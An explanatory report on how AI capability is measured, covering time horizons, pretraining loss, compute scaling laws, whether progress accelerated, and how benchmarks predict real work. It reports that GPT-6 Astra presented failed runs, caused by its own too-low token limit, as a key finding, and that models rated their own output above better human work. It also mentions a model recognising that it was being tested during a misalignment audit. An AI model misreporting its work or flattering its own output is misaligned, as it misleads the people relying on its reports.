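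The horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The suite's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can check most of the answers. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

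The November update therefore included work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

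## Measuring capability by prediction loss and training compute

Benchmarks and time horizons both depend on someone's choice of tasks. Another way to measure a language model is to test how well it predicts ordinary text. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Later training, much of it *reinforcement learning* (RL), rewards the model for completing tasks such as writing code. *Pretraining loss* measures how well the model predicts text at the end of pretraining, before any RL.

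To calculate it, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, researchers look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. Suppose a text has three tokens:

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave it | 50% | 25% | 80% | |
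| Negative logarithm | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The loss, or log-perplexity, is 0.77. *Perplexity* is e<sup>0.77</sup>, or about 2.2, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Loss has a fixed unit because predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A program that compresses text using this model's predictions needs about 1.1 bits per token. Cutting the loss from 0.9 to 0.8 saves as many bits as cutting it from 0.8 to 0.7, so loss is on a ratio scale as a measure of compression. Loss also doesn't saturate the way tests do, since even the best models can still improve their predictions. It has a floor, because no model can foresee every word a writer will choose, but nobody knows where it is.

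### The OpenAI and Anthropic curves

AI companies rarely publish their losses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist did so in a post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that argued for perplexity as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI had tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

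In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss curve. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and was still 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026, and was 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

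We can't tell from these numbers which company is ahead. OpenAI's latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, but Anthropic's models weren't given the same test, and loss depends on the text. It also depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 900 tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of 1.00, because the same total loss is averaged over fewer tokens.

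*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that loss on OpenAI's curve hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. But OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the curve, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for it. The test set is also small, and newer models may predict code better partly because developers now train on more of it.

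### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss has some advantages for setting such limits. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it may give warning of abilities nobody has tested yet. Developers can also measure it before they begin RL, which may itself be risky.

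Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that loss misses gains from RL. Anthropic compared OpenAI's losses with scores on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
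| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely changed while the index rose 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

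Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress loss misses in general. The data cover 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers and fitted the equation

ECI = constant + *a* × log-perplexity + *b* × release date

It explained 90% of the variance. At a fixed perplexity, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained. Ivanov found much the same result whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which slightly eases the worry about OpenAI's use of code.

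The release date in this equation stands for everything besides perplexity that improved over time, including both better RL and any tuning for the benchmarks behind the ECI. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity led companies to put all their effort into later training.

The second drawback of Kaplan's approach is that a company can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, because it gives that token a probability of zero, yet it could be as capable as any other model. Auditors would notice that trick, but there are subtler ones, such as changing how training winds down or adding a goal other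 than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, but to lower its ECI, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would do more good than harm.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to apply more RL to smaller models. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because heavy RL amplifies any mistake in the design of the rewards. Among four recent Claude models that went through later training together, the average misalignment score in an automated audit fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, since the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

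Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures taken after training, including the ECI.

### From compute to loss to benchmark scores

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Its relation to loss is remarkably regular. Research since 2017 has found that, for a given training method, loss roughly follows a power law:

loss = *E* + *A* × *F*<sup>−γ</sup>

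Here *F* is compute, *E* is the floor, and *A* and γ are constants. If γ is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. Developers use such curves to plan large training runs from small ones. Related curves, which predict loss on one dataset from loss on another, have remained accurate for runs with 20 times as much compute as any run used to fit them.

The relation between loss and benchmark scores is less regular, partly because of how answers are marked. On a multiple-choice question, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 30% and the most tempting wrong answer 25%, and be marked correct. A larger model might give them 40% and 45%, and be marked wrong, although it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did. Researchers concluded in 2024 that accuracy is hard to predict from scale because it depends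 on how probability moves between particular wrong answers, which pretraining loss doesn't track.

One response was to measure loss on the task itself. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers predicted a model's loss on each task from its size and the amount of training text, then predicted accuracy from that loss. The error was under 2 percentage points on four tasks, including MMLU, and averaged 4 points across all tasks. But they tested the larger models before pretraining had finished, so the forecasts didn't have to account for any later training.

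In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed *observational scaling laws*, which use existing models because outsiders can't train small versions of commercial ones. They reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few principal components. Within a family of similarly trained models, the main component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute.

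*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) applied this kind of forecast to AI agents. It compared methods that predict an agent's score directly from compute or release date with methods that first predict a general measure of capability, either the main component of benchmark scores or an Elo rating from human votes, and then convert it into a score. Unlike pretraining compute, release date can also reflect improvements in RL and in the software around the model, but it can't account for differences in score between models released on the same day.

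### Compute as a unit of capability

Compute has a true zero, and developers can count it, so it is a natural candidate for an external unit. The equation that links it to capability is

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in capability from multiplying compute by a given factor, and *b* depends on how good the training methods are. The gap between two models then measures how many times more compute the weaker model's developer would need to match the stronger one without improving its methods.

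The same equation can express the gains from better methods as an equivalent increase in compute. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 0.5 units of capability within one family of models, and that capability at a fixed amount of compute rises by 0.39 units a year. Better methods then add as much capability each year as multiplying compute by 10<sup>0.39/0.5</sup>, or about six.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also estimates about sixfold a year, but the estimate varies widely between model families. This is unsurprising because *k* appears in the exponent. In the example, a family that gains 0.8 units from ten times the compute implies a yearly factor of about 3, and one that gains 0.35 units implies a factor of 13.

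Errors in compute figures also distort estimates of efficiency gains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reported by 机器之心 that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that outsiders often guess too high. If an analyst overestimates a new model's compute by a factor of five and compares the model with a two-year-old one whose compute is known exactly, the analyst will underestimate the yearly efficiency gain by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five).

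Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to capability than loss, because better methods have driven most of the recent growth. The total for one training run also leaves out the compute developers use for experiments and for generating training data.

### Why neither measure fixes the gaps

Loss and compute are both measured in real units, but how either relates to capability is a separate question. In *General capability*, Lewis compares loss to reaction time. Reaction time also has a real unit and is related to intelligence, but few people would say that someone who reacts 10% faster is 10% more intelligent.

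Equal drops in loss may not be equal gains in capability, partly because loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text require difficult reasoning. If the model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 50%, its average loss falls by 0.016. Its loss would fall by the same amount if its probability for every token rose by a factor of 1.016, for example from 50% to 50.8%. The first change could make the model far more useful, while the second might go unnoticed.

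The same fall in loss also doesn't always correspond to the same rise in the index. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 4.7 points. From Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell three times as much, by 0.006, but the AECI rose by only 2 points. The two measures sometimes even rank models differently. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower AECI (175.8 against 177.4).

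Measuring capability by compute has the same problem as measuring it by time horizons. We can't tell from benchmark scores whether to use *C* or its exponential, which is proportional to *F*<sup>k</sup>, as the scale for capability. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability on the *C* scale, but more each time on the exponential scale.

The table compares two steps in Anthropic's progress, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 and from Fable 5 to the internal model of November 2026. The last two rows use the power law, under which the logarithm of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so they compare the steps by how many times more pretraining compute each would have taken if methods had stayed fixed. The floor of 0.2 is only an illustration.

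| Measure | First step | Second step | Second step ÷ first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI points | 29.4 | 16.4 | 0.56 |
| Fall in loss | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.86 |
| Fall in log of loss, if the floor is 0 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.96 |
| Fall in log of loss above the floor, if the floor is 0.2 | 0.457 | 0.693 | 1.5 |

The second step is about half the size of the first by the AECI, but about 1.5 times its size by the last measure. Anthropic could estimate the floor more precisely by training models of many sizes with the same method. That would show how much compute each step was worth, but treating equal multiples of compute as equal gains in capability would still be an assumption.

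## Whether benchmarks can show that AI progress sped up

Claims that AI progress has sped up rest on comparing how much models gained per year before and after some date. The comparison is valid only if equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability, which benchmark scores alone can't establish. The best-studied such claim is that progress sped up in 2024. Several recovered scales show a faster pace from that year, but Lewis has a detailed rival explanation.

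### The bend of 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted two joined straight lines to the capability of the leading models over time. The lines fit best when they met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast. The researchers counted only ratios above 2 as an acceleration, so this change fell just short of qualifying.

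Epoch AI later found much the same on the ECI, using data from December 2021 onward. A 2026 update compares reasoning models with other models instead of comparing time periods. METR's time horizons also began growing faster, a change Epoch AI dates to October 2024.

| Scale | Slower pace | Faster pace | Ratio | Start of the faster pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original capability units | 0.352 a year | 0.689 a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
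| ECI, all leading models | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | 1.9 | April 2024 |
| ECI, reasoning models against others | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 | September 2024 |
| Time horizons, first report | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 1.75 | 2024 |
| Time horizons, later analysis | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |

The first sign that time horizons were growing faster was based on only six data points, as *METR Time Horizons* points out, but the faster trend was still there when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026.

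The pace before the bend is the weakest part of the evidence. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.6 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. The earlier pace of 8 points a year therefore probably comes mostly from models older than GPT-4, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Starting the comparison with GPT-4 would make progress look more than ten times as fast after the bend. GPT-4's score is also uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version scores 4 points lower than the March one.

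The timing doesn't quite match the usual explanation either, which is that reasoning models caused the speed-up. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. But the data are so noisy that the estimated date could easily be off by a few months.

### False alarms in simulated data

*Rosetta Stone* used simulated data to test how well its method detects an acceleration. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers dropped scores below 5% or above 95%. Benchmarks got harder at a steady rate, while capability rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast.

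With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

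The researchers then simulated steady progress, and the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to report an acceleration when there was a doubling as when progress was steady. Someone who had considered the two equally likely should be about 72% confident of a doubling after such a report. The researchers recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate further.

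These simulations address chance but not distortion. As the researchers describe them, the artificial benchmarks became harder over time but didn't shift towards skills that the newest models happened to be good at.

### How new benchmarks could bend the scale

In Lewis's rival explanation, the apparent speed-up comes from the way people make benchmarks. Designers want tests that distinguish between current models and the next ones, so the content of the tests changes as models do. From 2024 there was a burst of new benchmarks, mostly about mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. A general scale built from these tests gives more weight to reasoning than before, so reasoning models' scores rise faster on it even if no skill is improving faster than it used to.

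Suppose reasoning improves by 1 unit a year throughout and everything else by 0.4. While reasoning has a quarter of the weight, the average rises by 0.55 a year. Once reasoning has three-quarters of the weight, the average rises by 0.85 a year, about 1.5 times as fast.

In a simple weighted average of two skills, changing the weights can't raise the pace of improvement by more than the ratio between the skills' rates. For a change of weights to explain the whole 1.95-fold speedup, reasoning would already have to have been improving about twice as fast as everything else before 2024.

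Lewis's main evidence is that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination (steeper slopes) of older ones, or about 2 times without the penalty on large parameters. Steeper slopes don't by themselves distort the capability scale, because the fit estimates each benchmark's slope and allows for it. If every curve were logistic, a steep test and a shallow one would give the same gap between two models. Lewis sees the steepness more as a symptom that new tests may measure a somewhat different ability, on which successive models are further apart. If they do, the fit can attribute the extra spread to the tests' slopes or to the models' capabilities, and it will probably do some of both.

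The release dates of the benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fit this story surprisingly well. The study lists 17 from November 2023 or earlier, none from the next four months, and 22 from April 2024, the month of the estimated break, or later. But the new benchmarks also include tests of video, geography and story-writing. Evaluators can also run a new test on an old model, so the dates alone don't show which tests were run on which models.

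### The join in METR's task suite

Lewis suspects a similar fault in time horizons, which look like independent confirmation. Roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks in METR's suite are mostly single-step ones from a set called Software Atomic Actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks from another set, HCAST. Lewis noticed that the share of tasks the leading models pass starts to rise faster at about 25%, which is where the short tasks give way to the long ones.

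Horizons may grow faster on long tasks even if ability improves steadily, because small gains in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year throughout, and each doubling of task length adds 0.6 units of difficulty among the short tasks but only 0.35 among the long ones. Horizons would then double every 7.2 months at first and every 4.2 months later, which almost exactly matches the reported acceleration.

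Lewis thinks this also explains why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR changed the data so that the model passed every short task. METR fits one curve to both collections, so the curve's slope is a compromise between the two.

That distortion looks too small to produce the bend. The difference between 9 and 12 hours is about 0.4 of a doubling. Over two years, doubling every 4 months instead of every 7 adds about 2.6 doublings. Judging by Opus 4.6, the single curve accounts for about a sixth of the acceleration.

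Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of task difficulty also count against a lasting change at the join. The only clear departure from a steady rise in difficulty was the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which the leading models crossed between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So horizons may well have grown misleadingly fast around 2024. But if the flat stretch fully explained the faster growth, growth should have slowed again once models passed 30 minutes, and it hasn't.

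### Checks on WeirdML, mathematics and open models

Epoch AI looked for the same bend in two narrower measures. One was an index built from WeirdML, the set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI first corrected each result for guessing and for questions on which a perfect score was out of reach:

corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) ÷ (highest achievable score − guessing rate)

A raw score of 55% on a question with a guessing rate of 20% and a maximum of 90% becomes 50%. Epoch AI then fitted the two-parameter IRT model to these scores and prepared the data in four ways to see whether the result depended on the choice of models.

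Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration. Lewis's account predicts this, because every model faces the same kind of task, so the mix of tasks can't shift towards reasoning. But WeirdML is only one benchmark, and its curve is shallow enough that noise could hide an acceleration. Machine-learning skills may also have improved at a steadier rate than others.

The other measure used only mathematics, so a shift from other subjects towards mathematics can't explain why it bent in 2024. Lewis replies that the subset combines an older benchmark, MATH Level 5, with newer, steeper ones. The discrimination of MATH Level 5 is 30–40% lower than that of the others. Lewis also thinks the bend is smaller here than in the full index, as expected if steeper benchmarks go with larger bends, but admits this may be wishful thinking.

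Neither check is decisive, but Epoch AI's table can be used for another check. If the upper part of the scale were stretched, any group of models would seem to speed up on reaching it. The best open-weight models did not speed up when they reached the level of the bend, about 128 points, in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. They gained 19 points in the 17 months before that, starting from LLaMA-65B, and another 19 in the 18 months after it, up to Kimi K2.5.

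That counts somewhat against a stretched scale, but also against the claim that the whole field sped up. Open models may have gained quickly before 2024 because they were catching up by using methods the leading companies already had. Catching up could equally hide a stretched scale or a real acceleration. The earlier pace is also uncertain because the 90% interval for LLaMA-65B is 12 points wide.

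### Reanalyses that could separate the accounts

Three reanalyses would help to show whether the bend comes from the models or from the scale.

| Reanalysis | Expected result if the scale causes the bend | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit other response curves | The bend shrinks or moves under some of them | Partly |
| Score each model only on benchmarks older than it | The bend shrinks, since nobody wrote those tests with the model in mind | Apparently not |
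| Use old and new benchmarks of equal discrimination | The bend shrinks, if steepness matters | Apparently not |

On the first point, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a clipped straight line, but it reports only how well the line fit, not whether the apparent speed-up remains. Some increasing transformation will always straighten the trend, so a test should check whether a plausible curve does.

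The second approach has problems too. New models score near the ceiling on old tests, which would hide an acceleration. They have also had more chance to see the questions in training, which could make progress appear to speed up when it hadn't. The third approach would leave few benchmarks to work with.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)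 adds that they saw employee surveys and results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's AECI. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

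Part of the rise could be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump may not happen again, while a steeper slope keeps widening the gap from the old trend.

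Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

Readers can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

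### How far warping affects the finding

The ratio of 1.9 compares gaps on a scale much like the ECI, so it also depends on which curve and benchmarks are used. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the choice of curve matters most for scores near the ceiling.

Epoch AI's index gives some outside support for a speed-up, so the speed-up is not just a product of Anthropic's private tests. On that index, Anthropic's best public models gained 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. From there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained about 22 a year, or 1.7 times as much. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the last model in the series. The ratio is 1.4 if the series ends with Claude Opus 5 in July instead, and about 1.9 if it ends with Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November, although Epoch AI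 may have refitted the index in between.

The size of the gap between two models can also depend on the index. Scores for o1 are nearly the same on both (142.5 on Anthropic's and 142.7 on Epoch AI's), as are those for GPT-4.5 (137 and 137.6). But the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5 is over 40% larger on Anthropic's index, where Fable 5 leads by 29.4 points, than on Epoch AI's, where it leads by 20.7.

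Evidence from outside benchmarks can help show whether progress sped up. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell about 1.7 times as fast per month in the seven months after April 2026 as in the 14 months before. Nobody chose that measure to suit reasoning models, but equal falls in loss, like equal gains in benchmark scores, don't necessarily mean equal gains in capability.

Forecasters are already using these ratios. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to imply that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast. They call the assessment the biggest reason for their forecast that AI will probably match a company's whole human research staff in 2027.

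Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. On the AECI, reasonable analysis choices give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so a benchmark index can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

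## Whether recovered capability predicts performance on real work

Researchers can also check an index against results that were not used to build it. If the ECI measures general capability, a model with a higher value should do better work for an employer, and two models with the same value should do about equally well. This comparison checks the index's construct validity. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that nobody can observe an ability directly, so the evidence that a test measures it is whether the test's results relate to other things as the ability should.

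The version of this check that is easiest to pass uses an index to fill in missing scores on benchmarks it already contains. Predicting scores on tasks left out of the fit, as Kearns did, is harder. But most benchmarks have clear instructions and answers that are easy to mark, and many jobs have neither. A model could do well on every benchmark and badly in such a job, and only results from real work would show this.

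An index that correlates highly with the quality of real work across many models can still rank the leading models poorly. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models of the past five years, and the index values of the current leading models are a quarter as spread out. If the scatter around the trend line stays the same, the correlation among the leading models is only about 0.46. The higher-rated of two models would do better work about 86% of the time in the full group but only 65% of the time among the leaders. Index values and the quality of work also both rise over time, so part of the correlation may only reflect when models were released. A useful index should therefore predict the quality of work better than release date does.

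### How benchmark designers justify their tests

Designers often don't explain why their benchmark measures the ability it is named after. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Twenty-nine experts read the papers and recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and what its designers concluded.

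The reviewers found that roughly half of the benchmarks test something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", that lacks a clear and uncontested definition. Only about half come with an argument that they measure what they should. 38% reuse material from existing benchmarks or exams, which models may have seen in training, and only 16% use statistical tests when comparing models.

These figures describe what designers wrote down, so they can't show how many benchmarks are invalid. A test may or may not predict real work, whether or not its designers defined and justified what it measures. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies and research groups publish outside conferences. Still, if half of benchmarks have no agreed definition of what they measure, combining them into an index won't provide one.

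### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI is well placed to check the ECI because it calculates the index and can judge its own staff's work. It began with one researcher, Anson Ho, who tried to get an AI system to do parts of his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* counted a task as done only if Ho would want to use the result. The system failed all of the tasks. When asked to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, it transferred some of the text but did badly on the footnotes.

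Epoch AI then put together a larger set of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders mark the results against the standards that apply to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two have roughly equal scores at the top of the ECI.

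A gap of 17 points is large for two models that are supposed to be equally capable. It would correspond to about 11 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, and about 4 on one with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's. At the recent pace of 15 ECI points a year, that is between three and nine months of progress.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested the previous versions of both models in an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, and got different results. The index values for those versions come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

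| Round | Model | ECI | Average on Epoch AI's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

In October, two models with nearly equal ECI values also did equally well on Epoch AI's tasks. Both then gained roughly 8 to 10 ECI points, but only the Claude model improved on the tasks. This comparison assumes that the tasks and marking stayed much the same between rounds. Epoch AI also changed how it fits the ECI in November, which may have changed some values.

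Hong and colleagues caution that a score of 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the job, because they may be meeting the easier requirements. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employer would reject that experiment no matter how many other requirements it met.

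A model's value to an employer can therefore jump when it meets the last few requirements. This has happened with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates making them and has removed the task from the set. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes progress look slower. If a model scores 100% on one task and 65% on five others, removing the first task lowers its average from 71% to 65%.

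Hong also found that models tended to rate their own output above better work by people, which is a reason not to use them as graders. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, a task on which two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor.

### How much one organisation's work can show

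The result is only as general as the sample of tasks. October's tasks fell into five categories. If November's did too, and the gap between the two models varied across categories with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about −2 to 36. More marking criteria for the same tasks would barely narrow that interval. Epoch AI's graders also judge work by the house style, and another employer might accept a cluttered chart that Epoch AI's designers would reject.

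*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) finds the reverse order on a different sample. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. It describes Astra as bad at software engineering and Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive.

The two results together are more favorable to the ECI than Epoch AI's result alone, because they are consistent with two models that have similar averages but different strengths. The previous versions of these models already differed in this way. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

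### Code that passes tests but isn't accepted

Software allows a closer comparison, because people can review the same code that a program has already scored. In a METR study of SWE-bench Verified published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and said whether they would accept each one.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate got an adjusted score of 50%.

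After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average about 24 points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and sometimes a failure to fix the original problem.

If the shortfall were 24 points for every model, the models' ranking and the gaps between them would stay the same. But approval seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, although METR is less sure of this. If that holds, the benchmark exaggerates progress as well as the level of ability. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work, so the study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

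### Trials of developer productivity

A model can also write acceptable code without saving anyone time. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

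METR repeated the experiment later that year and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both 95% intervals included zero. The trial had also become hard to run, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger.

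Over roughly the same period, the time horizons of leading models rose from about one hour to about five. The two measures needn't move together. Suppose, for example, that a task takes a developer two hours. Asking an AI agent to do it and checking the result takes 40 minutes, and if the result is unusable, the developer does the whole task by hand.

| Chance that the result is usable | 30% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
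|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time with AI (minutes) | 124 | 100 | 64 | 46 |
| Change from 120 minutes | +3% | −17% | −47% | −62% |

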